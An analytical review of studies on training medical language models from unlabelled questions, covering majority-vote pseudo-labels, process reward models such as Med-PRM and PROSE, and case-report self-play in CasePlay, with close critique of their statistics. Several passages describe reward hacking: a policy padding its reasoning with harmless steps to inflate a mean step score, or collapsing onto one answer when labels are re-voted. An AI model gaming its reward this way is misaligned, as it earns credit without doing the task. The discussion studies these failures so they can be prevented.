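Because there is no quick way to check a diagnosis, researchers who want to train medical models without new expert labels have often used majority voting on multiple-choice questions. Examinations suit this method because a program can count the votes for each answer and official answers already exist. Researchers can therefore train one copy of a model on the official answers and another on the model's own majority answers, then give both the same test. In the two studies closest to this design, the self-labelled copy did about as well as the one trained on official answers, though both results are less impressive than they sound.

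### Five hundred questions against ten thousand

Fang and colleagues started from 500 questions in MedQA's training set, without their answers. The policy read a few examples at a time and wrote new questions in the same style. It then answered each new question several times, and a majority vote set the reward. For comparison, they trained another copy of the policy on the full training set of 10,200 labelled questions.

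The table gives accuracy as a percentage. PubMedQA contains yes, no or maybe questions about research findings, and NephSAP contains multiple-choice questions on kidney disease.

| Model | Training | MedQA | PubMedQA | NephSAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | None | 53.4 | 54.4 | 24.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 10,200 official answers | 57.2 | 55.0 | 26.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 500 questions and voting | 56.9 | 55.3 | 27.5 |
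| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 58.2 | 32.1 | 29.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 10,200 official answers | 59.4 | 33.1 | 31.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 500 questions and voting | 59.1 | 34.8 | 30.9 |

The two trained Llama models differ by 0.3 points on MedQA, or about four of the test's 1,273 questions. A gap this small supports Fang and colleagues' claim that the two methods are comparable.

Training on the official answers raised Llama's MedQA score by only 3.8 points and Qwen's by only 1.2, or about 15 questions. Any method that does not lower Qwen's score will therefore end up at most 1.2 points behind expert labels. A single score near 58% on a test of this length has a margin of error of about 2.7 points either way. Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise, but Fang and colleagues give one score per model, so many of the differences in the table could be due to chance.

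Qwen's PubMedQA scores are also odd because they are close to chance. Random guessing among the three answers would score about 33%, and Qwen scored 32.1% before training on its own votes and 34.8% after. That 2.7-point gain is Qwen's largest in the table.

The quality of the medical questions is also unknown. In the mathematics experiments, a larger model rated the first round of generated problems at 3.6 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the original training set. Fang and colleagues report no such rating for the medical questions, and a 3-billion-parameter model wrote some of them.

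### Voting on questions written by GPT-4.1

Li and colleagues' study is a harder test for self-generated labels, because training on official answers raised their model's average score by almost seven points. In the first step of their method, MedSSR, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reads two labelled exam questions and writes a new one of similar difficulty. For some questions, a program also picks a disease from a list of 12,445 rare conditions and gives GPT-4.1 passages about it from research abstracts, Wikipedia, clinical summaries and textbooks. They adjusted how often this happened until a quarter of the new questions concerned rare diseases.

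GPT-4.1 writes the questions and options but doesn't supply the answers. Before any training, the policy answers each question eight times without seeing the passages, and its most common answer becomes the permanent label. Li and colleagues then use GRPO to train the policy, first on 43,000 of these questions and then on 43,000 real exam questions with official answers. They chose these exam questions because answering them requires reasoning.

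They tested several versions of this recipe on nine medical benchmarks. The table gives the average scores for Qwen3-8B-Base in per cent.

| Training | Questions | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 56.39 |
| Official answers | 43,000 | 63.12 |
| Pseudo-labels | 43,000 | 63.74 |
| Official answers, larger set | 86,000 | 64.24 |
| Official answers, then pseudo-labels | 86,000 | 64.96 |
| Both mixed together | 86,000 | 65.10 |
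| Pseudo-labels, then official answers | 86,000 | 67.03 |

Training on 43,000 questions with pseudo-labels gave higher scores than training on 43,000 questions with official answers on seven of the nine tests, and the average score was 0.6 points higher. On MedQA the scores were 75.6% with pseudo-labels and 75.0% with official answers, a gap smaller than the variation between repeated runs. I would call this a tie if the two training sets had contained the same questions, but they didn't, so the choice of questions could also have affected the scores.

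The result is hard to interpret because the self-labeled questions differed from the expert-labeled ones. GPT-4.1, a stronger model than the policy, wrote the synthetic questions under instructions to require several steps of reasoning, and for many of them it had a textbook passage to work from. Better questions may have made up for worse labels. The questions also contain medical information, so the policy can learn from an accurate description of a rare disease with its name among the options, even though the policy produces the pseudo-label itself.

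The order of training also matters. Training on official answers after pseudo-labels added 3.3 points, so a model that had finished learning from its own votes still had a good deal to gain from expert labels. Training on pseudo-labels after official answers added 1.8 points. Li and colleagues think the first stage draws out what the model already knows and the second extends it.

### How much of the gain is due to the pseudo-labels?

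Li and colleagues' headline figure is a gain of 3.9 points over training on official answers, but the full recipe used 86,000 questions and the main baseline used 43,000. The mixed run is a fairer comparison because it leaves out the benefit of training on the pseudo-labels first and can be measured against a baseline trained on 86,000 official answers. It scores 0.9 points higher than that baseline. Putting the pseudo-labels first adds another 1.9 points, which brings the full recipe's lead over the larger baseline to 2.8 points.

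Even this comparison favours MedSSR somewhat. Li and colleagues had already put the questions that need reasoning into the first 43,000, so the second 43,000 official questions were left over from that selection. They also report no run that trained on official answers in two stages, with the leftover questions first and the reasoning questions last. Such a run might also have gained from the ordering. The results support the claim that adding self-labelled questions helped at least as much as adding ordinary labelled ones, but they don't show that votes can replace expert answers to equally good questions.

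One of Li and colleagues' experiments gives further reason for caution. When they removed every rare-disease question from the synthetic set, the full recipe averaged 63.6% on the nine tests, below the 64.2% from 86,000 official answers. With 13% rare-disease questions, the share that arises when GPT-4.1 gets no extra passages, it averaged 67.2%. They attribute the difference to the mix of questions, but 3.6 points on general medical tests seems like a lot for a change in about one synthetic question in eight. Some of it may be chance variation in training. The four runs behind each average appear to be repeated tests of one trained model, so they wouldn't show how much the result varies when training is repeated.

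The gains over the smaller set of official answers were also uneven. The two largest were 8.4 points on Medbullets and 6.2 on MedQA, which draw their questions from the same source. The average gain on the other seven tests was 3.0 points. On MedXpertQA, an expert-level test, the full recipe reached only 20.7%.

The results on rare diseases look stronger. Qwen scored 62.5% before training, 67.5% with 43,000 official answers and 73.4% with the full recipe. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 68.6%, 71.5% and 75.2%. Adding the passages accounts for 2.3 points of Qwen's improvement. However, the list of diseases that guided the synthetic questions was also used to select many of the test questions. Li and colleagues removed 189 test questions that overlapped with existing training sets, but they describe no similar check against what GPT-4.1 wrote. GPT-4.1's own training data may well have included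 some of these public benchmarks.

Li and colleagues also ran the full recipe on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Every model gained between 8 and 11 points on the general tests. The smallest averaged only 38.6% before training, so many of its votes on questions of that difficulty would have been wrong. The gains don't show how useful those votes were, because every run used official answers at the end.

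### Why voting in advance stayed stable

Li and colleagues compared majority-vote labels fixed before training with labels updated at every step. With fixed labels, reward and accuracy kept rising for more than 1,000 steps. When the labels were updated, both rose at first, but then reward jumped to 1.0, accuracy fell, and the rollouts all gave similar outputs. Wei and colleagues mention the same pattern in SRT, an earlier method that also updated its majority-vote labels during training.

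Fixed labels and labels from a new vote at each step differ in how much reward a policy can get by ignoring the question. Suppose the policy drifts towards answering B to everything. With a new vote at each step, B becomes the label every time and every rollout gets a reward of 1. If the labels are fixed and spread evenly over four options, always answering B gets an average reward of 0.25. On the three questions out of four where the label isn't B, any rollout that still gives the labelled answer gets a positive advantage over those that answer B, so training pushes the policy away from always answering B.

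A thousand steps is also only about three passes through 43,000 questions, assuming the batch size of 128 that the published settings indicate. The extreme test by He and colleagues showed that fixing the labels doesn't always protect a model.

Training can also avoid an early collapse without fixing the labels in advance. Fang and colleagues took new votes throughout training but filtered out questions whose votes were too split or too unanimous. Over six rounds of mathematics training, their models' scores levelled off instead of collapsing. Retaking the vote may produce better labels as the model improves, whereas labels fixed in advance can never be more accurate than the untrained model's vote.

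### Can a 56% model write labels that are 99% correct?

To check the pseudo-labels, Li and colleagues recruited four senior and four junior physicians. Each group divided the same 200 synthetic questions among its members, so two physicians read each question with its label. The senior physicians marked one question as incorrect and harmful, and the junior physicians marked none. Three physicians then read another 300 questions and found three more errors, bringing the total to 4 in 500, or 0.8%.

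The model that produced these labels averaged 56% on the nine benchmarks and 62% on MedQA. If its labels had been as unreliable as its benchmark answers, roughly 87 of the first 200 would have been wrong. Voting among eight rollouts removes some errors but is unlikely to raise accuracy from 56% to more than 99%. So either the synthetic questions are much easier for the model than real exam questions, or the physicians missed errors.

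Both explanations are plausible. The physicians judged whether a proposed answer was correct, which is easier to get wrong than answering the question first and comparing afterwards, because it is easy to agree with a plausible answer. The junior physician who read the one faulty question in the first 200 did not flag it, and Cecil and Freedman's annotators missed most of the errors they were asked to find. Still, physicians would have had to miss dozens of wrong labels to explain the whole gap, so I suspect most of it comes from easier questions.

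The questions were probably "easier" in the sense that the model often knew the answer but gave it inconsistently. If it had got nearly everything right every time, it would have had little to learn, yet training on the pseudo-labels alone raised the average by 7.4 points. In the two examples of successful votes that Li and colleagues print, the winning answer got five and six of the eight votes. Training the model to answer such questions more consistently is useful, but the low error rate then applies only to questions within the model's knowledge. It is little evidence of how good the labels would be on questions as hard as those in the tests.

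Researchers could check the accuracy of self-generated labels cheaply and without physicians by having the untrained model vote on a few hundred real exam questions and counting how many of its labels match the official answers. Li and colleagues do not report such a figure.

In one failure examined in detail, a 55-year-old woman has a weak right hand, wasting of the muscles at the base of the thumb and mild pain running from her neck to her shoulder. The correct answer was carpal tunnel syndrome, a compressed nerve at the wrist, but all eight rollouts gave a compressed nerve in the neck. The reasoning in the printed rollout is coherent but starts from the false premise that carpal tunnel syndrome doesn't usually cause wasting of those muscles. Wasting is a hallmark of the condition in advanced cases.

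With that label in place, GRPO would penalise any rollout that got the diagnosis right, giving it an advantage of −2.65 if it were the only correct one in a group of eight. Li and colleagues argue that such cases are rare and that later training on official answers can correct them, but this works only if the official questions cover the same misconception. A hospital that skipped this last stage to save on labels would lose the chance to correct the error.

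### Other comparisons with human labels

I know of no independent replication of either study's medical results. A few other papers compare generated labels with human ones, but their generated labels come from a source other than the model being trained.

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data RL*, had GPT-4o write and answer questions from a task description and retrieved passages, then trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 500 of them. Qwen's MedQA score rose by 8.9 points to 64.5%, and they report that across their tests the method nearly matches reinforcement learning on the full human-labelled data. Their choice of questions may help explain such a large gain from only 500. They preferred questions on which Qwen occasionally gave GPT-4o's answer but usually didn't. Where GPT-4o was right, its labels could therefore correct Qwen's habitual mistakes, whereas a majority vote over Qwen's own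 answers would always select the most common one.

A comparison on chest X-rays found a small advantage for human labels. *MEDFACT-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to answer yes or no questions about medical images, using labels from a system that looks up related medical information. The model reached 97.6% accuracy on one X-ray collection, against 98.6% when the first stage of training used human annotations. On 2,573 test cases, that means about 61 errors instead of 35. The system that supplied the labels had scored only 87.8% on the same test, about ten points below the model trained on them, so the result should be checked before anyone relies on it.

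Majority voting by the model being trained has produced less consistent results on medical images. *Med-Evo* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to unlabelled test questions, and some scores fell below those of the untrained model. The paper did not include a comparison with expert labels.

### What the examinations leave out

Only the final answer counts on these tests, not the reasoning. In one of Li and colleagues' successful examples, a five-year-old has delayed speech, drools and has had trouble swallowing since infancy. Five of eight rollouts chose the right diagnosis, Worster-Drought syndrome, which impairs control of the mouth and tongue from birth. The paper prints one rollout that chose this diagnosis and one that didn't, and both wrongly say the syndrome is another name for congenital central hypoventilation syndrome, a breathing disorder.

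The vote determined the answer letter but didn't correct the false belief. In training, the winning rollout would receive full reward despite the mistake, as it would have with an official answer key. Exam scores therefore can't show whether the model trained on expert labels has learned sounder medicine than the one trained on votes, even when the two scores are equal.

The question about the woman with the weak hand shows another limit of exams. A doctor unsure whether the nerve was compressed at the wrist or the neck could test how well it conducts signals, but the exam question offers only four diagnoses. It also scores every wrong answer the same, whether the result would be a few weeks in the wrong splint or an untreated emergency.

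## Why does majority voting stall on multiple-choice questions, and does scoring the reasoning help?

Li and colleagues' voting stayed stable on medical questions because they fixed the labels before training. Test-time reinforcement learning usually takes a new vote at every step, and it has achieved little on multiple-choice tests. The six models in Zuo and colleagues' main comparison gained an average of 24.4 points on MATH-500, where a model writes its own answer, but only 2.4 on GPQA, where it picks one of four options. GPQA's science questions may have been too hard. In *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the answer options explain the small gains.

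### Same problems, different answer format

Researchers used majority voting to train a model on AMC competition problems. In one run the model wrote its own answers, and in the other it chose among four options. Both runs used the same problems, starting model, optimiser and training procedure. Accuracy rose steadily when the model wrote its own answers, but with four options it rose at first and then collapsed.

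Both runs used the same mathematics problems, so medical difficulty can't explain this. Besides limiting the number of possible answers, the options let a model test each one against the problem and give a blind guess a one-in-four chance of being right. The experiment shows that the format matters, but not which of these features causes the harm.

Fan and colleagues attribute the stall to the loss of what Zuo and colleagues call the "lucky hit", in which scattered wrong answers correctly earn nothing because they don't match the vote, even when the vote is also wrong. With only four options, unrelated mistakes end up on the same letter. The table shows a wrong vote in each format, with eight rollouts.

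| | Four options | Free answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 2 (option A) | 1 |
| Winning wrong answer | 5 (option B) | 2 (the same wrong number) |
| Other wrong answers | 1 (option C) | 5 (all different) |
| Rollouts with the correct reward | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Advantage of the winning wrong answer | +0.77 | +1.73 |
| Advantage of the right answer | −1.29 | −0.58 |

With four options, the five incorrect Bs get a reward and the two correct As don't, so only the C gets the correct reward. With free answers, the two matching errors and the right answer get the wrong reward, and the other five answers get the correct one.

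Both updates push the model towards a wrong answer, but the free-answer update pushes about a third as hard. On the earlier measure of reward noise, 1 − a − b, the four-option case scores 1 − 5/6 − 1, or −0.83, and the free-answer case scores 1 − 2/7 − 1, or −0.29. If these splits were typical, and lessons from one question carried over to others, the vote would have to be right on about 45% of multiple-choice questions for training to help overall, compared with 22% of free-answer questions.

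Scattered mistakes are also less likely to repeat. If the model tried again, a different wrong number might well win the vote on the free-answer question, while B would probably win again on the multiple-choice one.

Fan and colleagues measure the effect with a "protection gap", which is reward accuracy minus label accuracy. Reward accuracy is the share of rollouts that get the same reward an answer key would have given, and label accuracy is the share of questions on which the majority vote is right. The gap was +0.246 with free-form answers and +0.001 with four options.

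If the majority vote is right, every rollout gets the correct reward, but if it is wrong, only rollouts that gave a different wrong answer do. The gap between these figures is therefore the share of all rollouts that gave a wrong answer other than the majority's on questions the vote got wrong. That share was about one in four with free-form answers and about one in a thousand with multiple-choice questions.

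A gap of +0.001 is remarkably small. When the majority vote on a four-option question is wrong, there are two other wrong options, and the model must have almost stopped choosing them. If all the rollouts agree, the gap is zero in any format, so its small size may be partly a result of the collapse. The opposite accuracy trends are better evidence that the format matters.

On medical questions, majority voting stalled but did not collapse. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average single-answer accuracy on four tests rose from 63.5% to 67.1%, but the accuracy of a majority vote among 16 answers barely changed. Its answers also became much less varied, as in ordinary sharpening.

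### Scoring each step

Fan and colleagues' remedy, PROSE, keeps GRPO and the unlabelled test questions but replaces the vote with a process reward model. They used an 8-billion-parameter model that Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Med-PRM*, had trained to judge medical reasoning. For each step of a rollout, Med-PRM gives a probability p that the step is sound. The reward is the lowest of these:

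r = min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ), or 0 if a program can't extract a final answer

Without the zero, the policy could earn high rewards for good reasoning that never reaches an answer.

In the example of five Bs, two As and one C, if the lowest step scores are 0.8 and 0.7 for the As, 0.3 for each B and 0.2 for the C, the As get advantages of +1.94 and +1.46, each B gets −0.49 and the C gets −0.97. Training then reinforces A, the right answer, even though B won the vote. This works only if Med-PRM detects the error in the B responses. Yun and colleagues built Med-PRM from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is also one of Fan and colleagues' two main policies, so Med-PRM and that policy may make some of the same mistakes.

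Taking the lowest score prevents a simple form of reward hacking. If a rollout's four steps score 0.95, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.90, their mean is 0.76. Adding four harmless steps that score 0.98 each, such as restating the patient's age, raises the mean to 0.87. The minimum stays at 0.30 until the policy fixes or removes the weak step.

When the model was trained on MedQA's five-option questions with the mean score as the reward, the reward approached its maximum of 1.0, but accuracy ended 0.9 points below the untrained model's. With the minimum score as the reward, the reward levelled off at about 0.73 to 0.75 and accuracy rose by 8.5 points.

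The minimum step score has its own weaknesses. A policy might raise it by writing fewer or vaguer steps, in which Med-PRM is likely to find fewer faults. A false alarm also becomes more likely with each added step. If a judge wrongly marks down 5% of sound steps, independently of one another, about a third of sound eight-step rollouts will have at least one step wrongly marked down.

### What PROSE gained

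The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in per cent, averaged over 16 answers to each question. DDXPlus questions describe artificial patients, and the model chooses the diagnosis from a short list.

| Test | Untrained | Majority vote | PROSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, five options | 63.6 | 67.2 | 72.4 |
| MedQA, four options | 65.4 | 67.6 | 75.6 |
| MedMCQA | 55.6 | 57.3 | 62.3 |
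| DDXPlus | 69.5 | 76.1 | 85.8 |
| Average | 63.5 | 67.1 | 74.0 |

PROSE beat voting on every test, by 6.9 points on average. For both methods, a separate run trained the policy for each test.

Fan and colleagues also say that the trained model nearly matches GPT-4o-mini, which averaged 74.4%. They report testing every model the same way, but their twelve scores for GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Flash 2.0 are identical to those Yun and colleagues published in 2025. Fan and colleagues probably copied these scores. If so, the comparison with GPT-4o-mini mixes two test procedures. The comparison with voting doesn't have this problem.

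Training Llama on five-option MedQA also raised its accuracy on three other test sets, from 55.0% to 56.1% on MedMCQA, from 65.7% to 72.3% on DDXPlus and from 63.4% to 72.8% on four-option MedQA. The last result is weak evidence of transfer, because four-option MedQA uses the same questions with one wrong option removed. The DDXPlus gain is also uncertain, because the main results list the untrained model's accuracy as 69.5%, which would cut the gain from 6.6 points to 2.8.

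Med-PRM can also improve answers without any training, by picking the best of several. The next table compares the two uses by average accuracy (in per cent) on the four tests, with 16 answers to each question. In the weighted vote, each answer's total is the sum of its rollouts' scores.

| Policy | Trained by voting | Untrained, Med-PRM picks the best | Untrained, weighted vote | Trained by PROSE |
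|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.3 | 70.0 | 69.8 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.4 | 71.5 | 72.5 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.2 | 68.5 | 68.3 | 73.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 56.1 | 63.3 | 60.5 | 61.4 |

For the three larger policies, training with Med-PRM's scores worked better than using them to choose among finished answers. It also means the hospital running the model needs Med-PRM only once, for training, although that training is expensive. At 1.7 billion parameters, choosing among finished answers worked better on three of the four tests. Fan and colleagues suggest that a weak policy can't reliably produce better reasoning even when trained to, while selection needs only one good rollout in 16. PROSE still beat voting by 5.3 points at that size.

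The smallest policy reached 87.1% on DDXPlus after PROSE training, ahead of Qwen3-4B (85.6%) and Llama (86.3%), though it trailed both on the other three tests. DDXPlus is also where PROSE gained most. High scores on it may depend more on learning how its artificial cases are put together than on medical knowledge.

### MAPLE and its small tests

PROSE grew out of *MAPLE*, which the same researchers had published in March (Fan, Pu and colleagues, 2026). *MAPLE* used Med-PRM to choose a pseudo-label. Each rollout's vote had a weight that rose with its lowest step score, and the answer with the greatest total weight became the label. If each of the five B votes in the example had a weight of 0.2 and each of the two A votes had a weight of 0.9, A would win by 1.8 to 1.0. Training then rewarded the rollouts that matched the label, as in ordinary voting.

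The later study compared a pseudo-label chosen by Med-PRM with the full PROSE reward. On five-option MedQA, accuracy was 67.2% with voting, 70.9% with the Med-PRM label and 72.4% with PROSE. Most of the improvement over voting came from choosing better labels. The rest came from graded rewards, which can score a nearly sound rollout above a badly flawed one.

The MAPLE paper doesn't report how large its tests were, but the sizes can be estimated from the percentages. Nearly all the MedQA scores based on one final answer per question fit a test of 126 questions, about a tenth of the full test. For example, 34.13% is 43 out of 126. Some of the scores would also fit 63 questions, but this one wouldn't. Most scores on MedMCQA and DDXPlus are whole percentages, which suggests 100 questions each. With 100 questions, a score near 70% has a margin of error of about nine points either way.

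Training accounts for only two of the six additional correct answers that MAPLE reports on MedQA. Reported accuracy rises from 68.25% (86 correct answers) to 73.02% (92), but the first figure is for the untrained model with majority voting, and the second is for the trained model with Med-PRM picking the best answer. The untrained model got 90 right when Med-PRM picked its best answer. With majority voting, both models got 86.

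The claim that MAPLE beats QwQ, a model four times its size, on the medical part of MMLU is even weaker. It relies on a score of 90.48%. Most other scores on that test are consistent with 108 questions, but 90.48% of 108 is 97.7, which isn't a whole number of correct answers. The score is consistent with 21 questions or a multiple of 21, so it may come from a different set of questions.

The tests in the PROSE study may be as small. All 32 of its scores for selection by Med-PRM are whole percentages, which suggests either tests of about 100 questions or rounding. PROSE still looks better than voting because it won on all four tests with each of the three larger policies, but the size of its advantage is much less certain.

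### How Med-PRM learned to judge

Yun and colleagues started with 11,678 questions that had official answers. These were all 10,178 MedQA training questions and 500 each from MedMCQA, PubMedQA and MMLU. A language model wrote 16 solutions to each question. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then judged whether each step was sound in the solutions the researchers kept, which cost about $20 in total.

Gemini's prompt included the correct answer and an instruction to mark as unsound any explanation that didn't match it. The prompt also included passages retrieved from clinical guidelines, medical textbooks, a collection on rare diseases and StatPearls, a reference work for clinicians. In one solution, a step attributed excess amniotic fluid to posterior urethral valves, which block the flow of urine from the fetus. A retrieved passage explained that this blockage leaves too little fluid, so Med-PRM could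 mark the reasoning down from that step onwards.

A physician and two senior medical students checked 180 steps. Their judgements correlated with Gemini's at 0.74 on easier questions and 0.71 on harder ones, where 1 is perfect agreement. The steps came from only six questions, though, so the check is weak evidence of agreement across the range of medicine that Gemini judged.

Med-PRM is designed to take retrieved passages as input, along with the question and the reasoning. Fan and colleagues' formula for PROSE lists only the question and the steps. If they left the passages out, the guidelines influenced the reward only through Med-PRM's earlier training.

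### Step labels without an outside judge

In *MedS3*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2025) labelled reasoning steps without a judge such as Gemini. They took about 8,000 questions with known answers from 16 public medical datasets and had a small model explore different lines of reasoning. To value a step, they had the model answer several times from that point and calculated the fraction of correct answers. In one example, the correct option was C and the five answers were C, D, E, C and E, so the step's value was 0.4.

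A step can be wrong and still lead to the right answer. In the later version of the work, which Jiang and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference, a step is therefore also judged by its neighbours. If the value v falls at step i, the label is

yᵢ = vᵢ − max(0, vᵢ₋₁ − vᵢ₊₁), rounded up to a whole number

Suppose three successive steps have values of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The middle step gets 0.4 − 0.6, or −0.2, which rounds up to 0, so it counts as an error. If the third value had recovered to 0.8, the middle step would get 0.4, which rounds up to 1. A detour that the model later corrects is therefore not counted as an error.

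The method suits a hospital that can't send data to an outside company, but the method needs the correct answer to every question. It also works less well on hard questions, where even sound steps seldom lead to the right answer. Yun and colleagues found that two simpler versions of this kind of labelling correlated with the human judgements at 0.64 and 0.70 on the easier questions, but at 0.34 and 0.31 on the harder ones.

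Yun and colleagues took 64 answers to each question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared ways of choosing among them. A plain majority vote averaged 70.0% on seven tests. Of the four reward models used to pick the best answer, only Med-PRM, which was trained on Gemini's judgements, beat the vote, with 72.4%. MedS3's model averaged 68.8%, and the models trained on the two simpler kinds of label averaged 67.5% and 69.0%.

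Some of Med-PRM's advantage probably comes from showing Gemini the answer. *Med-REFL* (2025), which presents a related method, had GPT-4.1 rate reasoning steps without seeing the final answer and reports that these ratings were a poorer training signal than its own scores, which it computes from a tree of possible reasoning paths.

### How far is this free of expert labels?

PROSE trains the policy on questions without labels, but its reward comes from a model that learned from thousands of answer keys. The abstract's phrase "without labels" therefore applies only to the policy's training questions.

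| | Med-PRM | MedS3 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with known answers | 11,678 | About 8,000 |
| Source of the step labels | Gemini 2.0 Flash, which saw the answer | How often the model's own continuations reached the answer |
| Medical texts retrieved for labelling | Guidelines, textbooks, StatPearls and a rare-disease collection | None |

PROSE is therefore better described as a way to reuse expert labels. A hospital with 500 unlabelled questions could train its model on them without asking a physician for answers, because experts had already written MedQA's questions and the guidelines. This saves physicians' time, and the saving grows each time somebody reuses the reward model. A field without a large stock of answered questions would have no such labels to reuse.

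Anyone who can train Med-PRM already has 11,678 official answers and could use GRPO to train the policy on them directly. Fan and colleagues don't report this important comparison, so it isn't clear whether training a reward model first improves the policy more than using the answers directly. The DDXPlus result is some evidence that the reward model does more than pass on exam answers, since its training included no DDXPlus questions.

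Physicians can also improve the step labels. *MedPRMBench* includes solutions with deliberate errors, such as one that invents a blood test result for a tumour marker but still reaches the correct diagnosis, immature teratoma. Graded only against an answer key, that solution would get full marks. Of 20 general and medical models that judged such steps without special training, the best scored 75.4% on a measure that balances catching errors against false alarms. A Qwen3-8B model trained on physician-reviewed step labels scored 86.6%.

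Part of that lead comes from training on the same kinds of planted error that appear in the test. A closer comparison is between the model trained with the physicians' corrections and the same model trained without them. The corrections raised the share of errors it caught by 6.55 points and cut false alarms on sound solutions from 5.6% to 2.1%. The best version still missed nearly half of the cases where a solution skipped a necessary earlier step, and about a third of those where it left out a safety check.

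## Can unlabelled case reports, guidelines and patient records supply the reward?

All eight of Li and colleagues' rollouts shared a false belief about carpal tunnel syndrome that a neurology textbook could have corrected. Document-based rewards rely on such an independent source. A program hides part of a document, asks the policy to supply it and compares the answer with what was hidden, so the reward depends less on what the policy already believes. Med-PRM's training similarly used guidelines to help Gemini judge reasoning steps.

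### Hiding part of a text

The simplest thing to hide is the next word, which RPT and RLP ask the policy to predict after some reasoning. RPT's reward is

r = 1 if the prediction matches the document, and 0 otherwise

RLP measures how much the reasoning helped:

r = log p(x | text, reasoning) − log p̄(x | text)

Here x is the document's next token, p is the policy's probability for it after reasoning, and p̄ is the probability from a slightly older copy of the policy that doesn't reason first. If thinking about a patient's steroid treatment raises the probability of "relapsed" from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is log(0.5 / 0.2), or 0.92. Nobody has to write questions for this method, but many words in a case report depend on grammar or habit, so unless somebody filters them out, much of the training will be on predicting words of no medical interest.

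DuPO, a method from 2025, hides part of the question instead. The policy answers the question, then tries to recover the hidden part from its answer and the rest of the question. The reward falls as the distance d between the hidden part and the reconstruction grows:

r ∝ exp(−λ · d(hidden part, reconstruction))

Suppose a child weighs 20 kg and the dose is 15 mg per kilogram. If the policy answers 300 mg, dividing by 15 recovers the weight. If it answers 3,000 mg, the reconstructed weight is 200 kg, so the reward is low.

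Checking an answer by working back to the input catches arithmetic slips but not a wrong rule applied consistently. A model that uses the outdated factor of 12 to convert 80 mg of methadone to 960 mg of morphine can divide by 12 and recover the 80 mg. The check works even less well for diagnosis, because "appendicitis" doesn't determine a patient's temperature or blood count. The medical systems therefore mostly turn documents into questions with answers.

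### One case report in CasePlay

*CasePlay* (2026) trains two models, a proposer and a reasoner, on 4,281 open-access case reports published between 2020 and 2025. The proposer reads a report and writes multiple-choice questions with an answer key, which the reasoner answers without seeing the report.

One report describes a 35-year-old woman with six years of abdominal pain and diarrhoea. Her colonoscopy looked normal, but biopsies showed dense eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, in the lining of her gut. Her doctors diagnosed eosinophilic gastroenteritis and colitis. She improved on the steroid budesonide, relapsed when the dose was reduced, and recovered on adalimumab, a drug that suppresses part of the immune system.

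Before training, the proposer extracts up to four "knowledge points" from each report. It then writes one question about each, which keeps it from asking for the diagnosis every time. The reasoner answers each question four times, and the proposer earns a learnability reward:

r = 1 − 2 · |accuracy − 0.5|

The table shows the four knowledge points with invented results for the reasoner. The last column gives the rewards normalised within the group, as in GRPO.

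| Knowledge point | Keyed answer | Correct answers | Reward | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The eosinophil count in the blood can be normal | Dense eosinophils in the gut lining | 4 of 4 | 0 | −0.90 |
| Biopsies can reveal the disease when the colonoscopy looks normal | Eosinophilic gastroenteritis and colitis | 3 of 4 | 0.5 | +0.30 |
| Symptoms can return when budesonide is reduced | Steroid dependence | 4 of 4 | 0 | −0.90 |
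| Adalimumab can bring remission | Adalimumab | 2 of 4 | 1 | +1.51 |

The reasoner also grades each question on whether it requires several clues, several steps of reasoning and a choice between plausible options. The system normalises each grade separately, multiplies it by 0.2 and adds it to the value in the last column. The proposer then learns to write more questions like the fourth.

In the next phase, the reasoner trains on the questions with a reward of 1 for the keyed answer and 0 otherwise. The two phases alternate for 15 rounds.

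Clinicians supply the patient's history, the diagnosis and what happened after each treatment. The model chooses what to ask and writes the answer key. The grading step sees the question, the key and the proposer's reasoning but not the report, so only the proposer checks the key against the report. If the proposer misread the report and wrote a wrong key, the question would still earn the full learnability reward if the reasoner's answer matched that key half the time.

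The example also shows how a question can be more clear-cut than the case behind it. The woman's biopsies contained occasional granulomas, small clusters of immune cells that are typical of Crohn's disease. The diagnosis question leaves them out and lists Crohn's disease as a wrong answer. The fourth question bases its "most appropriate next therapy" on one patient's recovery.

### How much did the case reports add?

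The main experiment used Qwen3-8B-Base. Before self-play, a much stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote example questions and worked answers from a fifth of the reports. Both the proposer and the reasoner learned from these examples, and every self-play method in the table had this "warm start". The figures are accuracy in per cent, and the average covers seven tests.

| Training | MedQA | LiveClin | Average |
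|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 48.6 | 41.0 |
| Warm start | 83.6 | 66.0 | 63.1 |
| R-Zero: self-play without documents | 83.5 | 66.0 | 62.4 |
| SPICE: self-play with documents | 83.2 | 67.1 | 63.7 |
| Fixed questions by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.1 | 66.9 | 64.1 |
| DARC: self-play with documents | 84.8 | 70.5 | 65.0 |
| CasePlay | 85.4 | 72.3 | 66.2 |

R-Zero, which writes questions from its own knowledge, ended slightly below the warm start, while all the methods that used the reports ended above it. This is the best evidence in *CasePlay* that the reports supply something the model lacks. The differences among the methods that used reports are less certain, since CasePlay's confidence intervals over three training runs overlapped DARC's on all seven tests.

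The warm start accounts for 22.1 of the 25.2 points that CasePlay gained over the untrained model. Training on its 6,768 worked answers raised MedQA accuracy to 83.6%, above the 75.0% that Li and colleagues reached with the same base model and 43,000 official answers, although the two papers' test settings differ. A strong teacher that could read the reports seems to have contributed far more than the reward. In a separate experiment, CasePlay raised Fleming-R1-7B, an existing medical model, from 54.9% to 57.3%, so the method can also help a reasoning model that was first trained another way.

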